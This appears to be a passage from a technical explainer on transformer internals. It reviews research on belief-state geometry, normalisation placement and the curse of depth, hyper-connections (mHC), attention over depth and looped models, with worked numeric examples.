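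| Tokens seen | Belief in A, B, C | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the token after that is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same next-token prediction but very different predictions for the token after it. A hidden state that contained only the next-token prediction would not capture this difference.

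The transformers had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. For a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the final hidden state to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal, even on held-out inputs. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

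A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered the belief states well from the combined states of all the layers, but not from any single layer. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2$ = 0.95) and the differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31). Shai and colleagues explain that the model can discard distinctions before the last layer if they don't affect the next token. This agrees with the finding that probes recover more from intermediate states than from final logits. However, a regression on several layers also has more inputs, so it fits more easily.

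In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how one block builds the belief state for Mess3. The states formed a different fractal after attention and matched the correct one only after the MLP. Attention roughly starts from the initial belief and adds the correction that each earlier token would justify if it were the only token seen. In the three-state example, this rule gives (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) after "1, then 0", which can't be a set of probabilities because one value is negative. The correct answer is (1/2, 1/2, 0), so a nonlinear step has to follow.

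Large models seem to do something similar with processes they were never trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models with up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the maps recovered more about the belief states than the next-token probabilities alone would allow. Moving a hidden state towards a different belief moved the model's prediction towards the one that belief implies. This worked best in the last third of the layers. When hidden states were changed in early layers, later layers of the Qwen and Llama models tended to restore the original prediction, which looks like self-repair.

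The models didn't use everything they had computed, since tuned lenses trained to match the true probabilities instead of the model's output often predicted better than the model did. But the team had selected processes that the models could predict well, and linear maps also scored fairly high on sequences without the longer patterns. There is much less evidence from natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for such patterns and found only one group of features that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

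### Where the normalisation goes

Pre-norm normalises what each sublayer $F$ reads, while post-norm normalises the stream itself after each write. Peri-LN keeps the pre-norm input and also normalises the write:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + \mathrm{Norm}(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h)))$$

Post-norm repeatedly shrinks older content. Suppose every sublayer adds a vector as long as the current state and at right angles to it. The sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, so normalising it divides everything already there by $\sqrt{2}$. After 24 sublayers, as in GPT-2 small, the embedding would have 1/4,096 of its original weight. In a pre-norm model it would keep its full weight, though the stream around it would have grown.

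Peri-LN controls the size of each write, so every write adds a similar amount to the stream's variance. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the designs at three model sizes, training each model on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds.

| | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the stream across layers after training | Roughly constant | Grows exponentially | Grows roughly linearly |
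| Loss, 400 million parameters | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Loss, 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Loss, 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

Hidden states at different layers were also less alike in Peri-LN models than in pre-norm ones. The post-norm models trained so badly that they provide little evidence of how a well-trained post-norm model would behave.

Most of the arithmetic carries over to Peri-LN, because the final state is still an exact sum of writes, unlike in a post-norm model. To split one write among its attention heads or neurons, we also have to hold the extra normalisation fixed. Some experimental findings carry over too, since Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 already use this design. Lys and colleagues found the switch from the current token to the next one in Gemma-2-2B as well as in Llama and Mistral models, and Lombardo and colleagues saw the same three phases in OLMo2 as in Qwen2.5.

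### The curse of depth

Late layers in pre-norm models often have small effects. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the normalisation. Its best evidence comes from two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differ only in where they apply normalisation. In the pre-norm model, the deep layers produced similar states, and removing most layers after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the deep layers were important. Both models were trained to predict text, so that task doesn't by itself make late layers unimportant. *Mix-LN* (2024) had already reported the same contrast between pre-norm and post-norm models.

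The explanation starts from the slope of a pre-norm sublayer:

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{next}}}{\partial h} = I + \frac{\partial F}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)}{\partial h}$$

Normalisation divides by the size of the stream, so if the stream becomes ten times larger, the same small change to it has a tenth of the effect on the sublayer's write. With enough growth, the second term almost vanishes, leaving only the identity $I$, so the layer passes its input on nearly unchanged.

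This conclusion depends on writes not growing along with the stream, but GPT-2 XL's writes do grow. The proof also assumes random, independent weights, under which each layer multiplies the variance $\sigma^2$ by about $1 + 1/\sigma$, adding about $\sigma$. The variance then grows with the square of the depth, more slowly than the exponential growth that Sun, Song and colleagues treat as the upper limit. Deep layers would still approach the identity, but more gradually.

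The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. Layer 4 receives half the usual input and layer 16 a quarter, so these layers add shorter vectors to the stream and it grows less. By the same formula, the variance should now grow only in proportion to depth. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 without scaling and 25 with it. The normalisation's learned scale could cancel the factor, so the change affects training but not what the model can compute.

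Scaling lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71 and the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50. In the smallest model, removing a deep layer hurt performance more with scaling than without it, which suggests that the scaled model relied more on its deep layers.

An independent test did not confirm this. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found that scaling lowered the loss of a 360-million-parameter model from 2.18 to 2.16, but not that of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which went from 1.96 to 1.97. The scaled models' predictions also settled in earlier layers than the standard models' did, the opposite of what scaling is meant to achieve. Training length might explain part of the disagreement, since the larger model in this test was trained on about 235 tokens per parameter and Sun,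 Song and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model on about nine.

Kapl and colleagues got deeper layers to do more without changing the architecture. They started with a four-layer model and grew it by repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers, training it between insertions. The finished 1.7-billion-parameter models had almost the same loss as an ordinary one. But when a tuned lens was used to decode each layer's hidden state on a simple reasoning task, the grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer, while the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18. Two variants of the grown model scored 16.1% and 18.6% on math word problems, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model.

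So the normalisation can determine which layers matter, but it is not the only cause. Sun, Song and colleagues overstate its role when they call pre-norm the root cause, since pre-norm models trained differently can use their last layers more.

The usual fixes don't seem to be enough for extremely deep models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with Peri-LN or LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and pre-norm models stopped improving after 256. Chen and Wei (2026) report in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* that very deep post-norm models trained stably when the plain residual connection was replaced with a "highway" connection. With such models, researchers could check whether deep layers remain the important ones in large post-norm models.

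### Several streams instead of one

Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, keep several residual streams at each position. They usually start as copies of the embedding. If each row of the matrix $X_l$ is one stream, a sublayer computes

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + b_l\,F(a_l X_l)$$

The weights in $a_l$ combine the streams into one input, those in $b_l$ determine how much of the write each stream receives, and $M_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model learns to set all of these weights, which can vary from token to token.

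Suppose the two streams are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the sublayer reads half of each, so its input is (1, 1). The mixing step keeps 80% of each stream and adds 20% of the other, which gives (1.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.6). The sublayer's output, (0, 1), is added only to the first stream, so the new streams are (1.6, 1.4) and (0.4, 1.6).

The mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer, which can make training unstable. Amplification of just 10% per sublayer would compound to a factor of about 3,000 after 84 sublayers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured worst-case amplification of about 3,000 in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose loss jumped unexpectedly around step 12,000. Its method, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires $M_l$ to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one, so mixing can only average the streams. In practice the algorithm satisfies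 this approximately, and the worst-case amplification fell to about 1.6.

With four streams, the final loss was 0.021 lower than in an ordinary model of the same size. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 46.7% to 53.8%, compared with 53.2% for unconstrained hyper-connections. Training took 6.7% longer.

DeepSeek uses mHC in its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a faster version of it. In these models, the state at layer $l$ is a set of vectors whose sum is close to the ordinary residual stream. If each column of $M_l$ adds up to one, mixing preserves this sum, and only the sublayers' writes change it. In the example, the sum goes from (2, 2) to (2, 3), which is the old sum plus the write. If a model predicts from this sum, direct logit attribution still works once we include the weights in $b_l$.

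But the sum of the streams can hide differences that later layers use. The streams (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same sum as two copies of (1, 1), but a layer that reads only the first stream receives (2, 0) in one case and (1, 1) in the other. Copying one stream from one run into another would therefore be a different experiment from copying all of them.

*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams, and found that they pointed in distinct directions and exchanged information mainly in the early layers. Mixing was important in those layers, but suppressing it in late layers did little measurable harm. Even in the early layers, replacing the mixing weights with averages that ignored the current token nearly preserved the model's quality, so the model doesn't use all the flexibility it has. No one has yet tested whether lens readings fall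 into the same depth bands as in single-stream models, or whether features last as long.

### Attending to earlier layers

Attention Residuals, a 2026 design from the Kimi Team, goes further and gives each sublayer its own mixture of everything written so far. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to sublayer $l$ as

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{e^{\,q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\,q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_j)}}$$

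where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier sublayers, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for each sublayer. This is attention over depth, at a single position in the text.

In the two-number example, the embedding, attention write and MLP write were (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). An ordinary stream adds them to get (2, 3), which favours token B. A sublayer that weights them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 reads (0.3, 1.5), which also favours B. If the next sublayer weights them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, it reads (0.9, 0.5), which favours A. Applying the logit lens to these two inputs would make it look as if the model had changed its prediction, although the stored vectors are the same.

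There is therefore no single running state to decode. A lens on $x_l$ shows what one sublayer reads, not what the model would predict if it stopped there. A layer can also ignore an earlier write without erasing it, and a later layer can still use it. This removes one possible reason for a layer in a standard model to add the negative of an earlier write. The inputs don't have to get longer with depth, because an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. If the model forms its last state in the same way, we can still split a logit among the writes, but each term needs its own weight.

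A version that uses fewer resources divides the layers into groups. Outputs within a group add up as in an ordinary running sum, and each layer attends to the sums from completed groups and the current group's partial sum. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses this version with groups of four transformer blocks. The results on deleting and swapping layers would need to be tested again, because deleting a layer also changes how later layers distribute their attention over depth.

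### Running the same layers again

A looped model passes its state through the same group of layers several times before it predicts a token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a well-known example in 2025, aiming to let a model reason internally instead of writing out its steps. Looping also lets early layers use the results of later ones, which back-patching did artificially in ordinary models.

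*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied the logit lens to a model with four recurrent blocks. On the first loop, the top tokens after the first three blocks were mostly spaces, tabs and formatting marks. By the eighth loop, they were mostly digits, with a few fragments such as "TV". After the fourth block, the lens gave unrelated words, such as "heavier" and "colleges" on the first loop and "weekend" and "classrooms" on the eighth.

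When the lens is applied to the layers in the order they run, its output alternates between numbers and nonsense, probably because the lens doesn't suit the fourth block. Until the last loop, that block's output goes back to the first block instead of to the unembedding, so it doesn't have to resemble a prediction. Comparing the same block across successive loops is more informative, because the same weights process its output each time.

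The change from formatting marks to digits resembles what happens in ordinary models, where the type of answer emerges before the specific answer. It isn't evidence of step-by-step reasoning, because the lists contain several digits at once and the intermediate results of a calculation don't appear in the right order. Stronger evidence would be a known intermediate result that appears on one loop and changes the answer on a later loop when researchers replace it, much as replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

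Findings about relative depth don't transfer directly to looped models. A block halfway through the loop runs both early and late in the computation, and adding loops changes the total depth without adding weights. Deleting a block removes it from every loop, so repeating the deletion experiments fairly would require skipping the block on one loop at a time.
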